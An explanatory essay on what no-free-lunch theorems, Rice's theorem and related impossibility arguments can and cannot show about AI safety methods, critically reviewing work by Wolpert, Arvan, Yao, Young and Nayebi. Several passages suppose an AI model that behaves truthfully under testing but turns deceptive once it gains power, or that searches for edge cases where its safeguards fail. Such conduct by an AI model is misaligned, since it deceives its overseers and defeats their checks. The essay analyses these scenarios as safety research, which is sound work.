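# No-free-lunch arguments about AI safety methods: what they can and cannot show

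## What the no-free-lunch theorems say

A no-free-lunch theorem is a mathematical result about methods of learning or search. Some of these theorems show that all methods perform equally well on average across every possible problem of a given kind. Others show that every method fails badly on at least one problem. David Wolpert published the best-known ones in the 1990s, one of them with William Macready. The name, which Wolpert credits to the computer scientist David Haussler, refers to the saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch.

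Writers on AI safety cite the theorems because a safety method has to work in cases nobody has examined. A monitor that flags dangerous actions has to handle actions unlike those its designers tried it on, and a test before release covers only a sample of what a system will later do. Some people conclude that no safety method can work in general. Others reply that the theorems average over possible worlds quite unlike the actual one and so have no bearing on it. Still others think the theorems are mainly useful for checking arguments. A method that works, they argue, must rest on some assumption about its environment (the situation it has to cope with, including the facts it cannot observe), so one should name that assumption and look for cases where it fails. Judging between these views requires knowing what the theorems prove and under what assumptions.

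### Hume's problem and a count

In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. The Sun has risen every day so far, but it does not follow logically that it will rise tomorrow. The past success of such inferences cannot justify them without circularity, because expecting that success to continue is itself an inference from past to future. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes his results as, loosely speaking, a formal version of this problem.

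Suppose there are n possible inputs, each with one of k possible labels, and someone has observed the labels of m of them. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the result in its simplest form: exactly k^(n−m) functions from inputs to labels agree with the observations, and at any unobserved input, each of the k labels is assigned by exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions. This is because the observations leave n−m labels free, with k choices for each, and fixing one more label leaves n−m−1 free, whichever label one picks. So the observations rule out many functions, but the remaining functions are split evenly among the k labels at each unobserved input.

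For example, an AI system may meet five situations, and acting may be safe or unsafe in each. Testers have examined situations 1, 2 and 3 and found that acting was safe in all three. Before the tests, there were 2^5 = 32 possible labellings of the five situations as safe or unsafe. Now 2^2 = 4 remain, which differ only in situations 4 and 5. The table shows how many of these two situations each of three prediction methods labels correctly.

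| True labels of 4 and 5 | Predict safe, safe | Predict unsafe, unsafe | Predict safe, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safe | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| safe, unsafe | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| unsafe, safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| unsafe, unsafe | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |

The remaining prediction, unsafe for 4 and safe for 5, also averages 50%. A predictor that continues the pattern of the tests therefore does no better on average than one that expects the pattern to reverse. The same is true whatever the test results are. The first three situations can have eight patterns of labels, each pattern leaves four labellings of the other two, and the average over all 32 is still 50%.

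The result also holds for predictors that state probabilities. If the error of a prediction is the probability it gave to the wrong label, the average error is again one half, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. But predictors with the same average error can differ in how much their error varies from row to row. A predictor that always answers "50% likely to be safe" has an error of exactly one half in every row of the table, while the optimistic predictor in the second column is perfect in one row and entirely wrong in another. Someone who mainly fears the bottom row has good reason to care which of the two is used, even though their average errors are equal.

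Averaging over the four labellings gives each the same weight. Weights given to the possible environments or hypotheses before any data are seen are called a prior, and equal weights make a uniform prior. In this setting, a uniform prior is a rather strong assumption about the world, not a neutral statement of ignorance. A statistician who starts with equal weights on all k^n functions and updates by Bayes' rule ends with equal weights on the k^(n−m) functions that fit the data. Each label at an unseen input then has probability 1/k, just as it did before the first observation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics of the theorems, say that uniform averaging amounts to assuming that one cannot learn from examples, however many one has seen.

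So anyone who does learn must prefer some functions to others that fit the data equally well. Whatever produces this preference is an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues show how hard it is to do without one. Their example has 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18, and three observations: input 4 has label 4, input 8 has label 8 and input 11 has label 11. Nearly everyone will guess that f(x) = x, so that input 0 has label 0. But 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations, and 19^15 of them support each possible label for input 0. One function that fits is f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic modulo 19, which gives input 0 the label 9.

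The size of a hypothesis class (the set of candidate answers open to the learner) is not enough to justify rejecting the cubic as contrived. Learning theory recommends choosing from a small class, because a large one can fit almost any small set of data by accident. The straight lines modulo 19 form a class of 361 functions, and the cubics a class of 130,321. But this cubic also belongs to a class of 361, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x², and within that class it looks as natural as f(x) = x does among the lines. Choosing which small class to use requires some other reason, which the three observations cannot provide.

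Hume's charge of circularity applies to the argument that we should trust simple answers because they have often turned out right on past problems. Ebtekar and colleagues support the charge with a count. They treat a series of problems as one large learning problem, in which each "input" is the number of a problem and each "label" is the entire function that solves it. The original count then applies without change. After any number of solved problems, the possible continuations of the series are split evenly over all k^n candidates for the next function. They also give a toy model of evolution, in which each creature is born with a fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. After three days, with inputs 4, 8 and 11, only creatures that are right on those inputs remain. If the first generation was a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors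 do no better than chance on the fourth day.

### Wolpert's theorem for learning

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves a theorem that extends the count to supervised learning in general, meaning any procedure that receives examples with their correct labels and produces a rule for labelling further inputs. Inputs and labels come from finite sets. An unknown target f links them, and a training set d contains m labelled examples. A learning algorithm is anything that turns a training set into a hypothesis h, and its only information about f is what d contains. The target may be noisy, so the same input can have different labels on different occasions.

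Three further assumptions carry the weight. Wolpert scores a hypothesis only on inputs outside the training set, and calls the result off-training-set error, so an algorithm earns nothing for remembering the examples it saw. He counts a wrong label as a loss of one and a right label as zero. And he averages uniformly over all targets. Write Φ for the expected loss outside the training set. Then for any two algorithms A and B,

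E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B) for every training set d, and

E(Φ | m, A) = E(Φ | m, B) for every size m of training set.

With two labels, both sides equal 1/2, the score of a coin toss. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates this by drawing a classifier's performance as a curve over all possible distributions of data. A general-purpose classifier has a different curve from a specialised one, but the area under the two curves is the same.

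Wolpert's favourite illustration involves two scientists who each choose a learning algorithm from the same list. The first uses cross-validation. She repeatedly sets aside part of her data, trains each algorithm on the rest, and keeps the algorithm that best predicts the part set aside. The second does the same but keeps the worst. Because the list is fixed, each scientist's procedure maps a training set to a hypothesis, which makes it a learning algorithm too. The theorem therefore applies to both procedures, and they perform equally well when averaged over all targets.

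Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would not prefer cross-validation, and he writes that the theorems are in no sense a recommendation to believe in a uniform distribution. He uses the uniform average to compare algorithms before making any assumptions about the world. He concludes that cross-validation's success depends on some assumption about which targets are likely, and that nobody has yet managed to write this assumption down, although scientists constantly argue about other assumptions of the same sort.

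A formula in the same paper makes the dependence plain. For a given training set, the expected cost of an algorithm is a sum over all pairs of a target f and a hypothesis h, in which each term is

P(h | d) × P(f | d) × (the cost of guessing h when f is true).

The factor P(h | d) describes only the learner, and P(f | d) describes only the world, given the data. An algorithm does well to the extent that the two are aligned, so under this formula no algorithm is good independently of the world it is used in.

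The result also depends on how errors are scored. In an earlier working paper, Wolpert noted that some algorithms do better than others on a uniform average under quadratic loss, which squares the distance between prediction and truth. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1. A predictor that always answers 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 every time, whereas one that answers 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 1/2, because it is completely wrong half the time. The advantage is meagre, since the predictor that answers 1/2 has learned nothing about the target, but it shows that the claim "all methods are equal" does not hold for every measure of performance.

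### The theorem for search

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a similar result for search. A search algorithm looks for a point with a good value, such as the lowest cost or the highest yield, by trying points and observing their values. A red team does this kind of search when it looks for inputs on which a model misbehaves. In the theorem, a problem is any function f from a finite set X of points to a finite set Y of possible values. The algorithm's only information about f is the values it has observed so far, and it never tries the same point twice (if a real algorithm does, the repeats are not counted). Performance can be any function of the observed values, but it cannot depend on other things such as running time.

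Let v be a sequence of m observed values. For any two algorithms A and B,

Σ_f P(v | f, m, A) = Σ_f P(v | f, m, B),

where the sum runs over all functions f from X to Y. Each sequence of values is thus equally common, over all problems, whichever algorithm does the searching.

Three points p, q and r, each with value 0 or 1, allow eight possible functions. One algorithm tries p and then q. Another tries p, then q if it found a 0 or r if it found a 1. Under either algorithm, each of the four possible sequences (00, 01, 10 and 11) comes from exactly two functions, so a search for a 1 succeeds within two tries on six of the eight functions. Using the first value to choose the next point doesn't help because, across all functions, the value at an untried point is independent of the values already found. For the same reason, averaged over all functions, an algorithm that always climbs toward higher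 values is no better at finding a maximum than one that always descends, and neither beats picking untried points at random.

A second theorem in the paper covers functions that change during the search. The conclusion is the same if one averages over all the ways the function might change.

Wolpert and Macready expected readers to object that real problems are not a uniform sample of all functions. They agree, but argue that this by itself does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. Even if a problem has a lot of structure, there is no formal reason to expect an algorithm to succeed unless one knows that structure and has chosen the algorithm to suit it. They support this by averaging over all possible priors instead of all possible functions, and again find that every algorithm performs equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that giving all priors equal weight needs a justification,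 just as giving all functions equal weight did, and they think Wolpert has not provided one. I think this is a sound objection to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it does not refute the more modest point that "the world is not random" is no argument for a particular method.

Two algorithms with the same average performance can also differ greatly in risk. One may beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose narrowly on many. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction. It matters little for most uses of search, but a safety engineer who would accept many small losses to avoid a rare disaster has a reason to prefer the first algorithm, and the theorem doesn't count against that preference.

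### The worst case

A theorem in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*, does without the average. Take any algorithm that learns to assign one of two labels, and give it m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution D of labelled inputs with two properties. Some function labels every case from D correctly, so the task is perfectly learnable. And yet, with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the examples, the algorithm produces a rule whose error on D is at least 1/8. In symbols, for every A there is a D such that

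L_D(f) = 0 for some f, and P(L_D(A(S)) ≥ 1/8) ≥ 1/7,

where S is the sample of m examples and L_D is the probability of a wrong label on a fresh case from D. Unlike Wolpert's measure, L_D also counts inputs that the algorithm has already seen.

The proof uses the count from Hume's problem. Suppose only 2m inputs can occur, all equally often. A sample of m examples covers at most half of them. Across all 2^(2m) ways of labelling the inputs, the algorithm is wrong half the time on the inputs it hasn't seen. These make up at least half of the total, so its average error is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must give an error that high, and that labelling gives the distribution D.

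Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia use Markov's inequality to get from an expected error of at least 1/4 to the theorem's claim that the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Error can never exceed 1, so if it reached 1/8 with probability less than 1/7, the expected error would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, which contradicts the bound already proved. The theorem is not in doubt, since *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a formal version that a computer can check line by line.

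The fractions are small only because the algorithm can train on nearly half of all inputs. If it trains on a tenth of them, the same argument gives an expected error of at least 45% on some learnable task. A language model trains on a far smaller share of the texts it could receive.

The theorem shows that for every method there is an environment in which it fails. It does not imply that there is a single environment in which every method fails. The bad distribution is built to defeat one particular algorithm, and another algorithm has no error on it. In the example of the five situations, if situations 4 and 5 are unsafe, the predictor that labels both "safe" is wrong about both, while the predictor that labels both "unsafe" makes no errors.

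Regret, the usual measure of this gap, is how much worse a method does than the best available method in the same environment. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every method has an error of one half and a regret of zero, because no method could have done better. The textbook theorem is about regret, since a perfect rule exists and the algorithm misses it. But the algorithm that does better may be one that ignores the data and always gives the answer that happens to be true. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that losing to such an algorithm is no cause for concern, and that methods should be compared with others that people could actually have used.

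Even if every method fails somewhere, the methods need not be equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences. No method is best in that setting, because for every method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and in some others.

A claim about typical environments depends on how the environments are weighted. If there are 100 unseen cases with two possible labels each, and every labelling has equal weight, any fixed set of predictions gets between 40 and 60 cases right on about 96% of labellings. The method is then close to useless in most environments. With other weights the figure could be anything, including one that makes failures extremely rare. The worst-case theorem proves that a bad environment exists but doesn't establish how often anyone will encounter it.

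### The theorem and the proverb

Outside this literature, "no free lunch" is a proverb meaning that every benefit has a drawback, and many papers use it in that sense. For example, researchers train a language model to refuse harmful requests, find that it has become worse at mathematics, and put "no free lunch" in the title. They have found a trade-off between two qualities of particular models under a particular kind of training. The trade-off may be important, but it is an empirical finding, and a better training method could shrink or remove it.

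In the theorems, a method that gains on some problems loses on others by the same measure of performance. They do not treat safety and capability as separate quantities, and nothing in the mathematics implies that more of one means less of the other. An experiment in which safety training did not reduce capability would not contradict the theorems, because they cover all possible targets and the experiment samples only a few. In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian complain that even specialists understand the theorems badly, and suggest that many papers would never appear if researchers had to explain how they got round them. A paper that uses only the proverb does not need to explain this.

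## The view that no safety method can work in general

Some of the untested situations a safety method has to cover are too dangerous to create. Testers can simulate a power grid for a model to run, but they cannot responsibly give it control of a continent's real grids to see what it does.

Suppose a safe system has behaved well in every situation anyone has examined. Another possible system would have behaved identically so far but would cause a disaster in some future situation. The two are an indistinguishable pair, meaning that they produce the same evidence but call for different actions. The developer should release the first and withhold the second. A safety method that has only this evidence must treat both the same way, so it either approves a dangerous system or rejects a safe one. A method that rejects every system with a possible dangerous counterpart will never approve anything.

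In this form the view is a correct worst-case claim. It does not depend on averaging over all possible problems, so the usual objection to uniform priors does not apply. But it covers only methods that judge a system by a finite record of its behaviour, and it rules out only guarantees. Defenders of the view usually also want to show that other kinds of evidence fail, or that failure is likely and not merely possible.

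### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes both of these stronger claims in "'Interpretability' and 'alignment' are fool's errands", a paper in AI & Society. He describes the paper as peer reviewed and summarises it for general readers in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*.

By his figures, ChatGPT has around 100 billion simulated neurons and 1.75 trillion adjustable parameters, and users can give it any prompt they can think of. From this he infers that the number of functions such a model could learn is practically infinite. His next premise is that reliable alignment, which means making a model's behaviour fit human values, requires knowing how the model would behave across the whole range of conditions it could face. Researchers observe only a tiny part of that range, whether they test prompts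 or study the network's internal workings (interpretability research). No test has explored what a language model does with real power over humanity, because no language model has had such power.

In the last premise, Arvan compares the function "tell humans the truth" with one that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lies from then on. All data from before that date fit both functions. The date has passed, but any later one would do. The comparison is based on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later.

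Arvan concludes that nobody can know whether a model has learned a misaligned function until it misbehaves. He also makes the much stronger claim that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because infinitely more misaligned functions than aligned ones fit any body of data.

The number of alternatives does not establish this. Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that a model always tells the truth, 1/4 to the hypothesis that it starts lying on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. After ten truthful days, infinitely many lying hypotheses still fit the data, but together they have a probability of only 1 in 1,025. These weights are invented and may far understate the chance of lying, but they show that a count of hypotheses does not determine a probability without a prior. Giving every hypothesis the same weight would not help Arvan either, because infinitely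 many equal positive weights add up to infinity, not one.

His argument also applies to his own remedy. He thinks that only police, military and social practices can produce adequately aligned behaviour, by rewarding good conduct and deterring bad. But "comply when threatened with punishment" has rivals too, such as "comply until next January". If the number of rivals made misalignment overwhelmingly probable, it would also make it overwhelmingly probable that deterrence would fail.

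A question on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, illustrates the argument with gravity. All observations fit the theory that gravity will stop working in 2030, but people reject that theory because a simpler one is available. The questioner doubts that people can reject complicated theories about a language model for the same reason, since training can have complicated consequences that nobody intended. This worry is fair, but it concerns what training produces, and counting possible functions cannot settle that.

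A language model is easier to study than gravity in one respect, because its developer has every parameter. As long as the parameters stay fixed, they determine what the network computes on any input, including a prompt that gives a date in 2030 and offers control of a power grid. A developer with only the behavioural record could not tell Arvan's two functions apart, but the parameters determine which of them, if either, the network computes. However, nobody can run every input, and researchers cannot yet work out the answer from the parameters. Arvan replies that networks are so complex that researchers must interpret them largely by observing their outputs and internal activity. That may describe current methods well, but his conclusion requires that no better method is possible.

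For some devices, engineers already have better methods than testing every case. A commenter on the LessWrong question gives the example of a microprocessor's division circuit. If it takes two 64-bit numbers, there are 2^128 possible pairs, and testing them at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. After a faulty divider led to a recall that cost Intel 475 million dollars in 1994, the company turned to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design is correct on every input. The same commenter mentions the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it, so programmers no longer have to test for that error. The commenter does not claim that such tools would align a superhuman AI, but the examples refute the inference that nobody can be sure when there are too many cases to test.

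Safety is harder to specify than the divider's task, however. Everyone agrees on what correct division is, and a few lines of mathematics can state it.

### Specifying harm

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues that nobody can write the equivalent lines for harm. The paper is a preprint with no journal or conference listed on its title page. Young asks for feedback and collaborators in a footnote.

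Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information that a specification contains. Young's theorem is

I(O; I) < H(O).

The right-hand side is the entropy of O, which measures in bits how uncertain we are about whether a case is harmful before we consult the specification. The left-hand side is the mutual information, the part of this uncertainty that the specification removes. The theorem therefore states that the specification never removes all of this uncertainty.

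Young's short proof says that the truth about harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks, whereas a perfect specification would lack none. The proof depends on what "external" means. If it means only that someone other than the designer decides what counts as harm, the proof fails. For example, if a committee rules on four situations, a designer who copies down the four rulings has all the information there is. If "external" means that the specification is missing something, the theorem is true but assumes its conclusion.

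The theorem also sets no minimum size for the gap. A specification that misclassifies one case in a million can satisfy the inequality with a gap of about 0.00002 bits per case. And a designer can choose which way to err. A specification that treats every doubtful case as harmful is inaccurate, but a system that obeys it may still avoid all real harm.

This kind of caution fails in Young's main example, where a medical triage system has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. If it refuses to choose, nobody gets treated. Minimising total harm may favour the five, while minimising the worst harm to any individual favours the one. Young measures such ambiguity by "semantic entropy", the entropy of the distribution of meanings that people give to a word, so two equally common readings of "harm" amount to one bit. This ambiguity is a real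 problem for anyone who writes safety rules, but it fits badly with a theorem that assumes a single true classification O. When people mean different things by harm, somebody has to decide whose meaning applies, and more information about O cannot settle that choice.

Young also conjectures a "No Free Lunch for Semantics", according to which no finite learning process can give an agent a complete model of an ambiguous concept. Young uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no algorithm is guaranteed to find the right meanings from finite data, so this argument too concerns guarantees and complete success. Young does not conclude that safety work is hopeless, and recommends systems that recognise their own uncertainty and act cautiously when it is high.

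### Two preprints on perfect safety

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes far more sweeping claims. It is also a preprint with no journal or conference on its title page, and Yao reports that a computer-checked version of the core theorems was still in progress.

The paper opens with a paradox about machine learning, which people use because they cannot list all the rules that a task requires. According to Yao, a learner will follow a safety rule reliably only if its examples mark out the rule's whole boundary, and producing those examples would require the list that nobody has. The same reasoning would imply that no network can learn to recognise cats, since nobody can list the rules for that either, yet networks do it well after training on a tiny share of all possible photographs.

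One of the theorems that follow is simple and correct. For any finite set of tests, some policy (a rule that maps inputs to outputs) passes them all and fails catastrophically on another input. This is the indistinguishable pair again, with the same scope.

Another theorem concerns how hard it is to check that a policy is safe. Yao takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and builds a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs, and deciding this for arbitrary formulas is coNP-complete. A single counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known method avoids exponential time on the hardest formulas, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The theorem is sound as a claim about perfect safety, but it covers all policies, including those built to be hard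 to check, and a designer can choose from a class that is easier to check.

The theorem also applies only when almost no error is tolerated. A formula may fail on just one of its 2^m inputs, so the proof works only for tolerances below 2^(−m). This threshold shrinks as systems become more complex. With 30 yes-or-no inputs it is already slightly less than one in a billion, and a single typed sentence contains hundreds of bits. The proof therefore does not support Yao's claim that one in a billion, the failure rate Yao argues society will demand from powerful systems, falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. Above the threshold, random testing can tell a perfect policy from one that fails too often, though at one in a billion this takes billions of tests drawn from realistic conditions.

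Yao is right that a small failure rate can still be too high. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion will fail every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year. If each failure were a catastrophe, this would be unacceptable, and a developer would need either a much lower rate or safeguards that stop a single failure from becoming a catastrophe.

Yao's proof that safe policies are vanishingly rare is faulty. Yao states that the robustly safe settings of a neural network's parameters have measure zero, so a random draw has no chance of hitting one. In the proof, each setting has a safety margin and counts as safe if that margin is at least ε. Yao then claims that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always push the margin below ε, but also says, correctly, that the margin varies continuously with the parameters. If a margin is strictly greater than ε,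 any small enough change leaves it greater than ε, so the setting lies inside a region of safe settings with positive measure. The theorem doesn't require the network to be useful, so one example is a network so strongly biased toward refusal that it refuses every request, and still does when its parameters change slightly.

Yao's own simulation fits poorly with the claim. Of 50,000 randomly drawn linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Such policies were rare, but random sampling still found them, and training does not sample at random. Another theorem, that a typical training path will never meet the safe set, assumes that the set is extremely thin and that the path has no tendency to head for it. The second assumption fails for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, which heads for a single point. The ball gets arbitrarily close to that point, which is enough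 if a small error is acceptable.

Yao also counts policies directly. Four yes-or-no inputs make 16 situations, and there are 65,536 policies that choose between two actions in each. If only one policy is safe, the safe fraction is 1 in 65,536, and with ten inputs it falls to about 1 in 10^308. Allowing one mistake in the smaller case raises the number of acceptable policies only to 17, so the result still holds if a small failure rate is allowed. It depends much more on the assumption that every situation has exactly one safe action. If either action is safe in 12 of the 16 situations, 4,096 policies are safe, or 1 in 16. Engineers can also build functions that are rare among all functions. They routinely build the function that adds two numbers correctly, which is just as rare.

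The claimed theorem that no alignment technique works on every policy has a simple counterexample, a technique that replaces any policy with one that always refuses. Yao constructs a policy that does the opposite of whatever a given technique would produce, but then treats that policy as unchanged after the technique has modified it.

Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results often matter little in practice, and replies that capable AI systems are optimisers, so a misaligned one will search for the edge cases where its safeguards fail, making deployment the worst case. This is a good reason to care about the worst *input* to a given system, but the hardness theorem is about the worst *policy* that someone might ask a verifier to check. Searching for bad inputs does not make a system's own policy hard to verify.

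Yao's second 2025 preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, which also names no journal or conference on its title page, is about universal approximators, families of networks that can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. Yao argues that almost every smooth function is dense with "catastrophes", points where a small change of input causes a large change of output. Yao says the same is true of real tasks, because people can make a trained network err by altering its input imperceptibly. Yao concludes that a useful network must learn catastrophic functions and must therefore fail catastrophically itself.

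The argument confuses what a family of functions can represent with what one member does. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, yet f(x) = x is a polynomial and has no sudden changes. Yao attributes the claim about smooth functions to a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney. But Whitney's theorem about typical smooth maps from one plane to another shows that their singularities lie along curves, so most of the plane has none.

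Yao also offers a formula for how much of the input space is safe:

safe share ≤ K × exp(−αC/δ^d).

Here C is the network's complexity, d is the number of input dimensions, and K and α are constants. According to the proof sketch, a point is safe if the ball of radius δ around it crosses none of the boundaries where catastrophes occur. A smaller ball cannot cross more boundaries, so the safe share should rise as δ shrinks, but in the formula it falls toward zero.

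The altered inputs are better evidence than the theorems because they show that networks in use are fragile, though not that every useful network must be fragile. Yao also derives that interpretability, debate between AI systems and AI-assisted safety research are all self-defeating, because any system able to do such work would be a universal approximator. These corollaries depend entirely on the main theorem.

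### Undecidable properties of programs

People sometimes confuse these arguments with older results about what computers cannot decide. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, helps separate them by sorting impossibility results partly by domain. "Symbolic" results are about formal mathematical models, and "data" results are about systems that learn from observations. On this scheme, Arvan's argument and the no-free-lunch theorems for learning are data results, and results based on Rice's theorem are symbolic.

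Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever stops or ever enters a harmful state. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide correctly for every program whether it has it. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for harmful states. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, enters a harmful state if the checker calls it harmless, and stops without entering one if the checker calls it harmful. The checker would be wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

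*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that check programs. A well-behaved system that is accurate and trusted at verifying whether programs enter harmful states cannot also be a human-level reasoner. Roughly, an accurate checker must give no verdict on the mischievous program, but a person who trusts the checker can work out that it will give none and that the program is therefore harmless.

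In these results, the checker has the complete text of the program but lacks a procedure that always gives an answer, so more data would not help. In the no-free-lunch theorems, the learner lacks information about cases it has not observed, which more computing power would not supply.

Engineers can also work around undecidability in many cases. Rice's theorem rules out a method that decides safety for every program, but it does not prevent people from proving that a particular program is safe or from writing only programs that are easy to check, as Rust's users do for memory errors. The theorem also does not apply to a network with fixed parameters that handles inputs of limited length in a fixed number of steps, because one could in principle test every input. If the network can write and run its own programs, safety is again undecidable for those programs unless someone restricts them.

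Several of the safety results in the survey, like Yao's, concern perfection. "Unexplainability", for instance, means that certain decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. It does not rule out explanations that are slightly inaccurate. Brcic and Yampolskiy also observe that one argument for the uncontrollability of AI would apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans.

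### The cost of agreement

A related but better-supported view allows for error from the start. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (since retitled *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*), Nayebi (2025) asks how much people and AI systems need to communicate to agree on what matters. AAAI, a peer-reviewed AI conference, accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting, according to Nayebi's LessWrong post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*.

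There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different priors over the states and exchange messages, and each message lets the others rule out some states. They succeed if, for every objective, their expected scores differ by at most ε, with a total probability of failure of at most δ. Nayebi proves that rational agents can always achieve this with a number of messages of order

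M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²),

where D is the number of states in the largest task.

The D term comes from the differing priors. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed earlier that two agents with a shared prior and one objective need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, ignoring constants. Without a shared prior, Nayebi's guarantee for the same case is D + 10,000 messages, and D, the number of states, is about a trillion for a task with 40 yes-or-no features. This is an upper bound, so the agents may need fewer messages.

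Nayebi also proves a lower bound that grows with the number of objectives and agents. When either number is very large, no protocol can avoid the overhead, even if all the agents cooperate and have unlimited computing power. He calls this a no-free-lunch principle, but the name fits only loosely because the bound is a minimum for every method, not a comparison between methods. In his analysis, limited computing power and noisy messages cause further exponential slowdowns.

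Unlike the proofs that demand perfect safety, this result holds even if a small failure rate is allowed, since ε and δ are part of the problem. It does not hold when there are few objectives and few agents, and Nayebi does not claim that it should. He gives explicit algorithms for reaching agreement and discusses conditions that make it more feasible. He advises designers to choose a limited set of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values. The framework omits some dangers, because it assumes that the agents are motivated to cooperate, and agents can agree on a score that is wrong.

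The lower bound's practical importance depends partly on who has to supply the required information, and when. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, one participant suggested that a language model already learns about human values from its training text, so developers would then only need to point to the right part of what it knows. The reply was that building such a pointer means resolving the same ambiguity among M objectives during training, and that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The critic accepted this but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are far easier to obtain than others. If the training text that developers collect anyway supplies most of the information, alignment can still be practical even though the bound holds.

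## The view that the theorems do not bear on the actual world

Arvan and Yao require a safety method to work in every logically possible environment. Others in AI safety think this demand is misplaced, because a method has to work in only one universe, and ours is highly regular. Unsupported objects fall today as they did yesterday, and photographs of cats resemble other photographs of cats. It doesn't matter if a method would fail in a universe of pure noise, because nobody will use it there.

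AISafety.info, a website with introductory articles on the risks of advanced AI, takes this view in a short article. Its writers respond to people who infer from the theorems that fully general intelligence is impossible, and that worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) are therefore overblown. They accept that an algorithm that beats chance on some sequences has to do worse than chance on others. But those other sequences may be completely random or contrived to trick that algorithm, and we don't mind if it does badly on them. An AGI has to perform well only in our universe, whose laws give rise to a lot of structure. People already exploit this structure in research and development despite the theorems, and the writers expect machines to exploit it much more effectively.

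A reader commenting on the article adds a point from the alignment researcher David Dalrymple. If the standard is worst-case performance, brute-force search already meets it, because every other search method also has to try every point on some function, so the standard doesn't help in choosing between methods. Progress requires judging methods by their average performance, which Dalrymple considers harder. It is harder partly because somebody has to decide which environments to average over and how to weight them.

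### Chollet and the intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the theorems in 2017 to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass human intelligence. Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, since no algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. In his view, intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses.

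The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a detailed answer, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Its main example is a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

The rule contains no information about which way the coin is biased, but its forecasts soon reflect any bias there is. If the coin is fair, they settle near 50%.

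Learning from past flips can greatly reduce a forecaster's loss while risking very little. Suppose the loss on each flip is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who always says 50% loses exactly 1,000 bits over 1,000 flips, whatever the coin does. If every flip lands heads, Laplace's rule gives the flips probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 1000/1001. Their product is 1/1001, so the total loss is about 10 bits. If the coin is fair, the rule's average loss is about 1,004 bits, and no sequence of 1,000 flips can push it above 1,005. The result does depend on the scoring. If the forecaster has to name heads or tails each time and is scored on the number of wrong guesses, some sequence makes all 1,000 guesses wrong. But that is one sequence out of 2^1000, and it is extremely unlikely to occur unless an adversary chooses the flips.

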